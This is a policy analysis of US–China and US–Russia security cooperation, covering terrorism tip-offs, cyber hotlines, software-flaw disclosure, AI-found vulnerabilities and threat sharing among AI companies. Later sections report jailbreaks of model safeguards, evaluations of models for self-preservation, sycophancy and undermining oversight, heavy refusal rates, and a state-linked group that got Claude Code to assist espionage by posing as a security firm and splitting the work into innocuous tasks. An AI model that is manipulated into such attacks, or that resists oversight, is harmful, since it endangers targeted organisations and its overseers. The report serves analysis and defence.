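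Russia seems to have taken the warning seriously at first. One American official said the warning also mentioned a planned attack on a synagogue. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *FSB says it prevented 100 Ukrainian terror attacks in past 2 years* (2024) reports that on 7 March the FSB announced it had "liquidated" an Islamic State cell in the Kaluga region whose members were allegedly planning attacks on Moscow synagogues. The timing suggests that the tip helped, but the FSB had raided another jihadist group two weeks earlier and may already have been following the cell. A 15-year-old cloakroom attendant at Crocus said that staff heard about a possible attack soon after 7 March, and that the venue tightened its checks and brought in dogs.

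No attack came for two weeks. On 19 March Putin called the Western warnings "outright blackmail" intended to frighten and destabilise Russian society. Three days later gunmen entered the hall, met no significant resistance and killed more than 140 people.

The heads of both the FSB and Russia's foreign intelligence service said that the American information had been too general. Sergei Naryshkin, the foreign intelligence chief, complained that it had not allowed Russia to identify the attackers fully. This is consistent with the American claim that the warning named the hall, because the Russians could have known the place without knowing the people. In Saint Petersburg, the tip led the FSB to suspects, and their arrest ended the danger. When a security service knows only the place, it has to guard it until the attack happens or it decides that none is coming. Some American officials suspected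 that the Russians had decided this and relaxed after the first few days. The 48-hour limit in the public alert could have encouraged them, although it was advice to American citizens and may not have matched the private message.

Politics probably made matters worse. By 2024 Russia was fighting a full-scale war against Ukraine, which was using American weapons, and Putin had told the FSB that its most important work was there. By calling the warnings blackmail, he also made it awkward for officials to keep acting on them. But distrust alone is a poor explanation of what happened, because Russia had acted on an American tip in 2017, despite the hostility then, and apparently did so again in early March 2024. A leader's public contempt for a warning is weak evidence of how the security services handle it.

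The sender of a warning also takes some risk. After the Crocus attack, social media users cited the embassy's alert as proof that the United States was behind the attack, a claim that PolitiFact rated false. Washington had little Russian goodwill to lose by then, but a government trying to improve relations might warn only in private to avoid such accusations.

The public hears about such warnings mainly when an attack succeeds, as in Kerman and Moscow, or when leaders want to publicize cooperation, as in 2017. These few cases suggest only that a tip is most useful when the receiver can check it and use it to find the attackers.

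### The US–Russia cyber links

Intelligence services pass terrorism warnings through contacts they already have. For cyberattacks, the United States and Russia set up special channels. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three that Presidents Obama and Putin announced in June 2013, two months after the Boston bombing.

The first link joined the American and Russian computer emergency response teams, which help defend networks. The teams were to exchange information regularly about malicious software that seemed to come from each other's territory. The second link used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had connected the two governments since 1987 and had staff on duty day and night in the State Department and the Russian defence ministry. Either government could send a formal inquiry through them about a serious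 cyber incident. The third was a secure telephone line between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, for use if an incident became a crisis.

The cyber hotline between the United States and Russia was designed mostly to prevent misunderstanding. If an attack on an American power company came through Russian computers, American officials might not know whether the Russian government, a criminal or a third country was responsible, and quickly asking Russia could prevent a dangerous reaction. This works only if the Russian government answers honestly, which it has little reason to do if its own agents carried out the attack.

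In 2016, American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was interfering in the presidential election. The Senate Intelligence Committee counts at least five direct warnings to Moscow. The CIA's director warned the head of the FSB by telephone in August, and Obama confronted Putin in China in September. The administration then used the cyber channel for the first time. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, saw this as a response to Russia's frequent complaint that the Americans were not using the standard official channels, rather than as an escalation.

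According to NBC News, a message of 31 October stated that "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." It went through the nuclear risk centres, which now exchange emails and attachments. The Senate committee knows of eight messages, four from each side, and only three had any substance. The Americans also sent technical details of the hacking. Russia denied any connection with the hacking and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

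An intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled" and gave no clear warning of the consequences. The national-security blog emptywheel's *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016) objected to the leak because officials had criticised a crisis exchange in public. A government may well be less frank on a private line if it expects its messages to be leaked to the press.

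Rice believed the warnings as a whole had some deterrent effect, since Russia seemed able to interfere in the election more than it did, but she could not be sure. The effect of the hotline message cannot be separated from that of Obama's own warning eight weeks earlier. The message was also closer to a threat than to a terrorism tip, because the Americans thought they were writing to the people responsible. They gave the suspected attacker technical details of what they had detected and received a denial. The US–China AI incident channel could have the same problem if one side suspects the other's government of causing the incident.

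### The US–China agreement of 2015

In September 2015 the United States and China made a more ambitious agreement, which combined a hotline with limits on hacking. American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole business secrets for Chinese companies, and the Obama administration threatened sanctions shortly before President Xi was due to visit Washington. Xi and Obama then announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage.

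The promise did not cover ordinary espionage for national security, which both countries continued. It was also hard to check, because the same stolen aircraft design can help both an air force and a manufacturer. The EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* notes that the promise restated what both governments already claimed, without either admitting that it had ever done what it ruled out, and warns that the promise would be "merely window dressing" without work on compliance.

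To help with compliance, the two governments agreed to answer each other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity and, according to the Justice Department, to report back on the status and results of their investigations. Benton's *The US and China agree not to conduct economic espionage in cyberspace* says that senior officials would review complaints in a regular dialogue and use a hotline for problems that arose in it. Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* lists the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, among the Chinese participants in the dialogue. American officials might therefore be complaining about state hackers to the agency that employed them.

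The Council on Foreign Relations asked whether the agreement was a real breakthrough or a tactical move to avoid sanctions and save the summit. The later evidence is mixed. In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported a sharp fall in successful break-ins by groups based in China, but it found that the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Chinese military reforms, the public exposure of Chinese hackers, and the American charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014 may have contributed. A security company can also count only the break-ins it detects, so a switch to quieter methods would have looked much like restraint. The agreement may have reinforced a decline that had already begun, but it is difficult to credit it with more.

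Any restraint was temporary. By late 2018, American officials were openly accusing China of breaking its promise. That December, prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long campaign to steal business secrets. China rejected the accusation.

The 2015 agreement between the United States and China seems to have faded without either government formally ending it. In 2017 the Trump administration and Beijing replaced the dialogue with a new one on law enforcement and cybersecurity. They reaffirmed the 2015 commitments at a meeting that October, but regular meetings did not follow. There is no clear public evidence that either side used the hotline in a serious dispute. The threat of sanctions had helped produce the agreement, so China had less to gain from keeping it after the United States imposed tariffs in 2018, partly because of technology theft.

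## Software flaws: when states and companies disclose them and when they keep them

A government gives up little by warning a rival about a terrorist plot if the police catch the plotters, but it loses a way of spying when it reports a flaw in widely used software. Many offices in Washington, Beijing and Moscow run the same programs, including Windows and the open-source components inside most websites, so a single flaw can expose all of them to the same criminals. An intelligence service that knows about the flaw can use it to read a rival's files until the software's maker fixes it.

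The fix, called a patch, normally goes to customers in every country. When the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, tells Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, it also protects Chinese offices that install the patch. Rivals can help each other in this way without contacting each other or admitting anything.

A patch also alerts attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack people who have not updated. Anyone who learns of the flaw before the patch comes out has an even better opportunity to attack. Much of the dispute between the United States and China over software flaws is therefore about who learns of them first.

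### The American review

The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" here means its agencies' competing interests. The process covers zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Officials wrote the first charter in 2010 and kept the process secret until 2014, according to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in Zero Day, a newsletter on hacking and espionage. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, says that in the early years only the NSA reviewed its flaws, and not in the way the charter required.

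An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or withholding the flaw. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members, which include the CIA, US Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. Members have five days to say whether either choice would affect their work. The agency that found the flaw can call on experts to support its case, and if the members still disagree, they vote.

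If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. If it votes to withhold, it reviews the flaw every year until it decides to disclose it, the flaw becomes public, or an update removes it. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, board members have one business day to reconsider. The board can also disclose the flaw only to selected organisations, or limit how agencies may use it.

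A revised charter from 2017 lists the questions for members to weigh. Some concern defence, such as how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a patch. Others concern the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether agencies could get the same results another way. Members also consider what would happen to American companies and foreign relations if the government's knowledge of the flaw became public. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

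These judgements are difficult even for the software's maker, and a board of government officials is unlikely to know more. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that the company can count its direct customers but struggles to find out who has built its code into medical devices or banking machines.

Agencies don't have to submit a flaw for review if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or if a foreign government shared it under a memorandum of understanding, although they must report it to the board's chair. The exception for purchases is hard to defend on safety grounds. Sellers ask for such agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the flaws that escape review may be the ones that others are most likely to have already.

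Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the first hard number, 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023. The board had kept ten of these in earlier years. The appendix does not give the number of flaws the board kept, and the intelligence agencies do not record how many of the 39 the makers patched. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who studied budgets and interviewed officials, estimated in 2016 that the NSA held only dozens, as Fortune (2016) reported. Even a few dozen could matter, because each may last for years. Zero Day cites 2017 RAND research on a set of flaws that the government could get through an outside seller. Those flaws typically survived for seven years or more.

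A Windows flaw that the NSA kept secret later enabled a costly attack on others. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited the flaw, for more than five years. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had taken its tools. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and on 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a program that used it to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment.

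WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, Russia's interior ministry reported infections on about a thousand of its computers, and drivers at some Chinese petrol stations could not pay electronically. The United States later blamed North Korea. In June NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that Washington attributed to the Russian military, used the same flaw and spread to companies around the world. The NSA's late warning helped, since the March patch protected those who had installed it, but many still had not when WannaCry struck two months later.

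A rival can also learn of a flaw without a leak. The security firm Symantec found in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of NSA tools since 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed them by watching an American attack. An agency that uses a flaw it has kept secret therefore risks revealing it to the target.

The Century Foundation, an American think tank, argued after these attacks that the VEP was not working. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, had earlier defended it as a good process for a critical function. The published figures cannot show which view is right, because nobody outside the government can compare the flaws it kept with those it disclosed. EternalBlue is also stronger evidence against the early practice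 than against the current rules, because the NSA seems to have used it during some of the years when agencies were ignoring the charter. But the current rules are policy, not law, so a president can change them. Healey fears that the Trump administration, which has promised more hacking operations, could make keeping flaws the default.

### China's 48-hour rule

No comparable Chinese review is public, but China regulates what companies and researchers do with the flaws they find. In July 2021 its internet regulator, its police ministry and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued regulations that took effect that September. Companies that supply network products must report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours. B2B Cyber Security, a trade site, notes that this includes foreign companies in China. The regulations also forbid anyone from giving unpublished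 details of a flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

Engineers seldom finish a patch in 48 hours, so China's ministry learns about many flaws while hackers can still exploit them. A government might want this information for good reasons, such as protecting its own power stations. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also sets a deadline, giving manufacturers 24 hours to send authorities an early warning. But it applies only to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so a government's hackers would learn much less that is new from these reports.

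Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, found that China's industry ministry shares the Chinese reports with the national computer emergency response centre, whose partners include a branch of the Ministry of State Security. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) describes the security ministry as responsible for most of China's cyberespionage abroad. Cary told The World (2024), a public radio programme, that it was as if Washington made companies report flaws to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its civilian cyber defence agency, and then told the CIA and the NSA to become partners in the database.

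This is good evidence that Chinese spies can see the reports, but weaker evidence that they use them. In a one-sentence summary, the Atlantic Council says that the government shares the flaws with state-sponsored hackers, a slightly stronger claim than a list of partners can support. Microsoft added some support in 2022, when it said that a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-days probably reflected the first full year of the rule. But it did not trace any flaw from a company's report to an attack, and the groups may instead have become more skilled.

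Other evidence suggests that the Chinese state was collecting flaws before the rule. At international hacking contests, researchers break into current products for prize money, and the makers receive the details. Chinese researchers dominated the main contests until 2018, when the government stopped them from competing abroad, according to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022). Chinese organisers then set up the Tianfu Cup at home. Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese security contractor, include a discussion of a request to the police ministry for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the files, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

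The most famous test of the 2021 rule involved Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that programmers worldwide use to record what their software does. On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. Apache's volunteers prepared a fix, and the flaw became public around 9 December.

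The Chinese industry ministry learned of the flaw at about the same time as everyone else. Chinese media reported on 22 December that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. The company said that it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its reporting. The penalty was mild financially, but it showed every Chinese company that informing a foreign maintainer was not enough.

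If Alibaba had told the ministry within 48 hours, the Chinese government would have known about one of the worst flaws in years about two weeks before defenders elsewhere. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a now-disbanded US government panel, raised this danger in its 2022 report on Log4Shell. The ministry's complaint still had some basis, because Chinese companies and agencies also ran Log4j, and an earlier warning would have given the government time to find the exposed systems.

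Alibaba's engineer had followed the normal practice of reporting the flaw to the people who could repair the software, which protected users in both the United States and China. A Chinese researcher can still do that legally, as long as the ministry is also told. But the foreign maker now has to assume that a Chinese intelligence service may know about the flaw before the patch is ready.

### Microsoft's early warnings

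Microsoft has also faced this difficulty, because it gives Chinese companies advance notice of flaws in its own products. In 2008 it started the Microsoft Active Protections Program, through which it tells selected security firms about flaws before the monthly patches come out. Members use the time to update their antivirus and network products, so their customers have some protection while testing and installing the patch. Some members receive the details a day early and others considerably earlier. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft has included Chinese firms because they protect many Windows users.

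The programme depends on every member keeping the information secret. In 2012 Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese firm, for breaking its agreement after attack code from the programme appeared online. In 2021 Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked information before a wave of attacks on its Exchange email servers, which it at first blamed on a group backed by the Chinese state.

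The suspicion returned in July 2025 after attacks on SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents on their own servers. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated an attack on it in May at a Berlin hacking contest run by the security firm Trend Micro, which passed the details to Microsoft. According to Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, Microsoft notified members of its programme on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July and released its patches the next day.

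The patches were incomplete, and Microsoft had to issue emergency fixes from 20 July. By then attackers had broken into hundreds of organisations, including the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft named three groups based in China and linked two of them to the state. The Chinese government denied involvement.

Childs thought a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation. The timing supports him, but it is only circumstantial evidence. The attackers could have found the flaws themselves, or someone outside the programme who knew about them could have leaked them. Even if a Chinese member was the source, the leak might not have been an ordinary breach of trust, because a company under pressure to report flaws to its government may have to choose between honouring its contract and obeying the authorities.

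Microsoft changed the programme without publicly proving a leak. Bloomberg News reported in August 2025 that Microsoft would stop giving sample code demonstrating a flaw to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members would instead get a general written description when the patch was released to the public.

Microsoft's limit was sensible because the sample code is the most useful part to an attacker, and the description still helps Chinese firms protect their customers, though later than before. Microsoft also based the limit on a country's reporting law instead of accusing its companies of spying, so Beijing could respond by changing the law. But the limit puts ordinary Chinese users at greater risk, because their security products now need updating on the same day that attackers everywhere begin to study the patch.

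### Flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

Until recently, both governments dealt with flaws that skilled people found one at a time. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and for most of 2025 reports of such finds numbered in the single or double digits. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

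Anthropic decided against a general release of the model and instead gave access to partners who would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three examples that maintainers had already fixed. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a component that handles video, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The third was a combination of flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine.

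For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details. Readers can't recover the details from the code, but once Anthropic releases them, readers can use the code to check that Anthropic hasn't changed them. A rival government could use the same method to prove later that it knew about a flaw by a certain date.

The early numbers came from Anthropic itself, which did not release the raw data, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. Anthropic's later *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) does give figures for how many of the model's findings were confirmed. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these serious flaws. They confirmed that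 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094 (62.4 per cent). If that rate holds for the rest, just under 3,900 of the 6,202 would be confirmed as high or critical.

Repairs were much slower than discovery. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and that they had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to slow down. Timing partly explained the low number of patches, since by industry convention finders usually give makers 90 days before publishing the details. But the backlog also meant that Anthropic and its checkers knew of many unpatched flaws, which would have interested any intelligence service.

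| Stage, open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model reported, all severities | 23,019 |
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Estimated high or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of these, patched | 75 |

The partners also scanned their own software and found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic. Results from Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, give some outside support for the model's ability. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

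### Who got early access

Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all headquartered in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. In June it added about 150 more, including providers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet its security requirements. These organisations were based in over 15 countries, which Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not list.

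The British AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Axios reported that the NSA was using the model even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The public does not know whether the NSA was using it to repair American systems or to look for ways into foreign ones.

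Anthropic named no Chinese or Russian partner. It had stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, so a Chinese bank or software maker could hardly have applied. Partners had also agreed to keep their findings confidential, so other defenders could not use them at first. Anthropic let partners publish their findings about a month later, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

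President Trump then signed an order on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under its voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a model with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmarking process. This process can help American officials judge when a model is a concern, but because it is classified, it gives Beijing no reason to believe their conclusions.

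The order also set up a clearinghouse to check flaws that AI models find and to help distribute the patches. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the disclosure of flaws, criticized the order for not explaining how these flaws would reach defenders. This was a little unfair given the clearinghouse, though the order left the details open. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in July under the Treasury. It reports flaws to software makers through a disclosure platform that CISA already used, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that experts doubted whether a small, voluntary scheme could cope with the volume.

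Unlike the Chinese system, Gold Eagle lets American companies refuse to take part. But the order gives the NSA a role in forming it and does not bar agencies from using a flaw while the maker works on a patch. A Chinese official could make much the same complaint about Gold Eagle as American researchers make about the industry ministry's database.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further and sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access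 to Fable 5* (2026) says that its other models were unaffected, which would include Mythos Preview.

The immediate cause was a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had taken the matter to senior officials. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen identified only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Outsiders cannot check either account without seeing the evidence, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing the problem down.

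The letter's legal basis was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the technology, but its requirement applied to a British hospital as well as a Chinese spy agency. The law firm Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, and notes that the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada challenged the order in court.

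On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the restrictions on Mythos 5 only, for certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model to vetted partners. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks". DW reported that Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

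The episode may discourage companies from reporting flaws in AI safeguards. A developer that hears privately about a jailbreak can fix it, but one whose competitor tells the government first may be unable to offer its product for weeks. Alibaba had the opposite experience in 2021, when the Chinese government punished it for reporting a software flaw to the maintainers before telling officials. Companies in both countries now have reason to consider how officials will react before deciding whom to tell about a flaw.

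### The argument over selective release

Supporters of Anthropic's approach can point out that most of the flaws were still open in May. If the company had released the model to everyone, attackers could have used it to search for the same flaws. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary to him. He took seriously the claim that the industry needed time to prepare.

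The benefits also extend well beyond the partners. OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux are free software that anyone can update, and Chinese companies rely heavily on Linux. Microsoft's September update fixed roughly 972 flaws, a record, according to an article quoted by Schneier on Security (2026). Nobody has shown how many of those flaws were found by AI models, but Windows users in China could install the same update as users in the United States.

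If Chinese firms had been included, any that used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in its own product would have had to report the flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and the Ministry of State Security might then have seen it. The model itself would have been much more valuable than the sample code Microsoft had stopped sending to Chinese firms the year before, because it could keep finding new flaws.

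The objection that selective release arms one side is strongest for software that only the other side makes. Anthropic's published counts cover open-source projects and its partners' own code, but no Chinese commercial software. The companies that write that software therefore had no help finding its flaws, while an American agency with the model could take its time looking for them. Chinese officials would also have noticed that Anthropic presented these abilities as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. They could reasonably see the project as both defensive and a strategic advantage for the United States. Worry about Mythos later helped bring the two governments to talks on AI risk.

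The advantage may not last long. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argues that restricting release only gains time, because Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly through distillation (training a model on another's outputs). At least one group had also gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers. By October Anthropic was offering newer Mythos models to qualifying security professionals through a programme with three levels of access.

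A temporary lead can still help defenders if they use it to make lasting repairs, but it helps less if most of the flaws remain open when the next comparable model arrives. The quick arrival of comparable models should also weaken the case for stockpiling flaws. An agency that keeps a flaw is betting that nobody else will find it, and the old estimate of seven years looks much too long once several countries have models that can search the same code.

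A developer could also refuse to let a Chinese company use its model but still tell the company about a serious flaw the model finds in the company's product. The Chinese government would probably learn of the flaw too, but could use the flaw mainly against the product's customers, most of whom are often in China. The danger would be greater for routers and cameras sold around the world, and the developer might want a patch ready before it sent any details.

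American intelligence agencies might prefer that nobody sent such a report. The VEP covers flaws supplied by the government, its contractors and foreign partner governments, so it would not decide whether a private company reports its own discoveries. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a podcast with a guest who advises Anthropic, describes Glasswing as an attempt at a private version of the VEP. So far Anthropic has had to decide largely for itself which flaws to report and to whom, with no formal duty to consider users in a rival state.

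## What AI companies tell one another about threats

The biggest American AI developers share information about jailbreaks and attackers under a standing Frontier Model Forum agreement. They compete hard for customers, so their exchanges give some idea of what rivals will share when they are subject to the same laws and pose no military threat to each other. In 2026 they also began using the agreement against Chinese developers.

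### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what they could share, according to its March 2025 notice, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers large dangers, chiefly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Members can report vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model trains on. They can also report threats, which are attempts to manipulate a model or access it without permission, by sharing details of a suspected attacker or technical signs of an attack. Under "capabilities of concern", they can report that a model has become better at acting on its own.

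Sharing this last category is commercially awkward because such a report also shows competitors how far the sender's research has got. The agreement tries to limit the damage by restricting how recipients may use a report. They can use it to improve their safeguards, detect attackers, repair their own systems, design evaluations or do safety research. But the Frontier Model Forum also lists making synthetic training data to close known safety gaps as a permitted use, and this is part of building a model. The sender would find it hard to tell whether a competitor had learned only about safety from a report.

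The Frontier Model Forum has not described how a report is shared, including who may send one, whether every member receives it and how fast. In some simple early exchanges, Forum staff helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks Anthropic had published and misuse reports OpenAI had published. The Forum now has a confidential system that, it says, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't see whether or how the Forum enforces it.

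Little is known about the results. The Forum says that the reports led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies in the first year, but it gives no example and no count of reports. Its most specific claim is that members used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. Because its members fund it, the Forum is unlikely to announce a failure, so its account is better evidence that the companies' lawyers will allow such an exchange than that the agreement works.

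The Frontier Model Forum's later, public *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* (2026) sets out a scale for comparing jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. Assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easily someone else could discover it. Such a scale might have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar scores. A Chinese laboratory can also use the scale without learning a working jailbreak from it.

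The six members share the jailbreaks themselves only with one another. xAI is not a member, and neither are the main Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.AI. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build the most advanced models, but has not said which ones.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

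In early summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more open exchange, in which each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model, such as filters on its answers, so that the testers could see how the model itself behaved. Neither company had to give the other its test questions.

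*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. In these simulations, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, harder to jailbreak than general chat models.

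Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3, so its favorable finding is more believable than a company's verdict on its own product. Still, the tests covered only models that were already on sale. By the time the results came out on 27 August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and begun to replace its tested models.

At the start of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, complaining that OpenAI staff had used Anthropic's coding tool in breach of its terms, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. A developer can therefore let a competitor test a model without giving it general access.

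American and Chinese companies would find it harder to repeat the exercise on equal terms. Anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models and test them without asking, but Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. A Chinese company would need special permission to test Claude, and its thousands of test prompts might look very much like an attempt to copy the model.

### Public threat reports

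OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models since February 2024, and by October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum director's evidence to a congressional committee, uses such reports to show that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI to scout targets, break in and steal data. In November 2025, Google reported malicious software that, while running, used an AI model to write harmful functions. Anthropic had already described relatively unskilled criminals who developed and sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

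Publishing these cases does a company little harm because it has usually banned the accounts first. The company also chooses which cases to publish, and each one makes its models look powerful and its staff look vigilant. It sees only what attackers do on its own service, so it loses track of them if they move to a competitor's model or run a downloaded one.

The best-known report, which Anthropic published on 13 November 2025, describes a spying campaign the company had detected two months earlier. Anthropic blamed a group it called GTG-1002, and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The operators told Claude it was doing defensive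 tests for a security firm, and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

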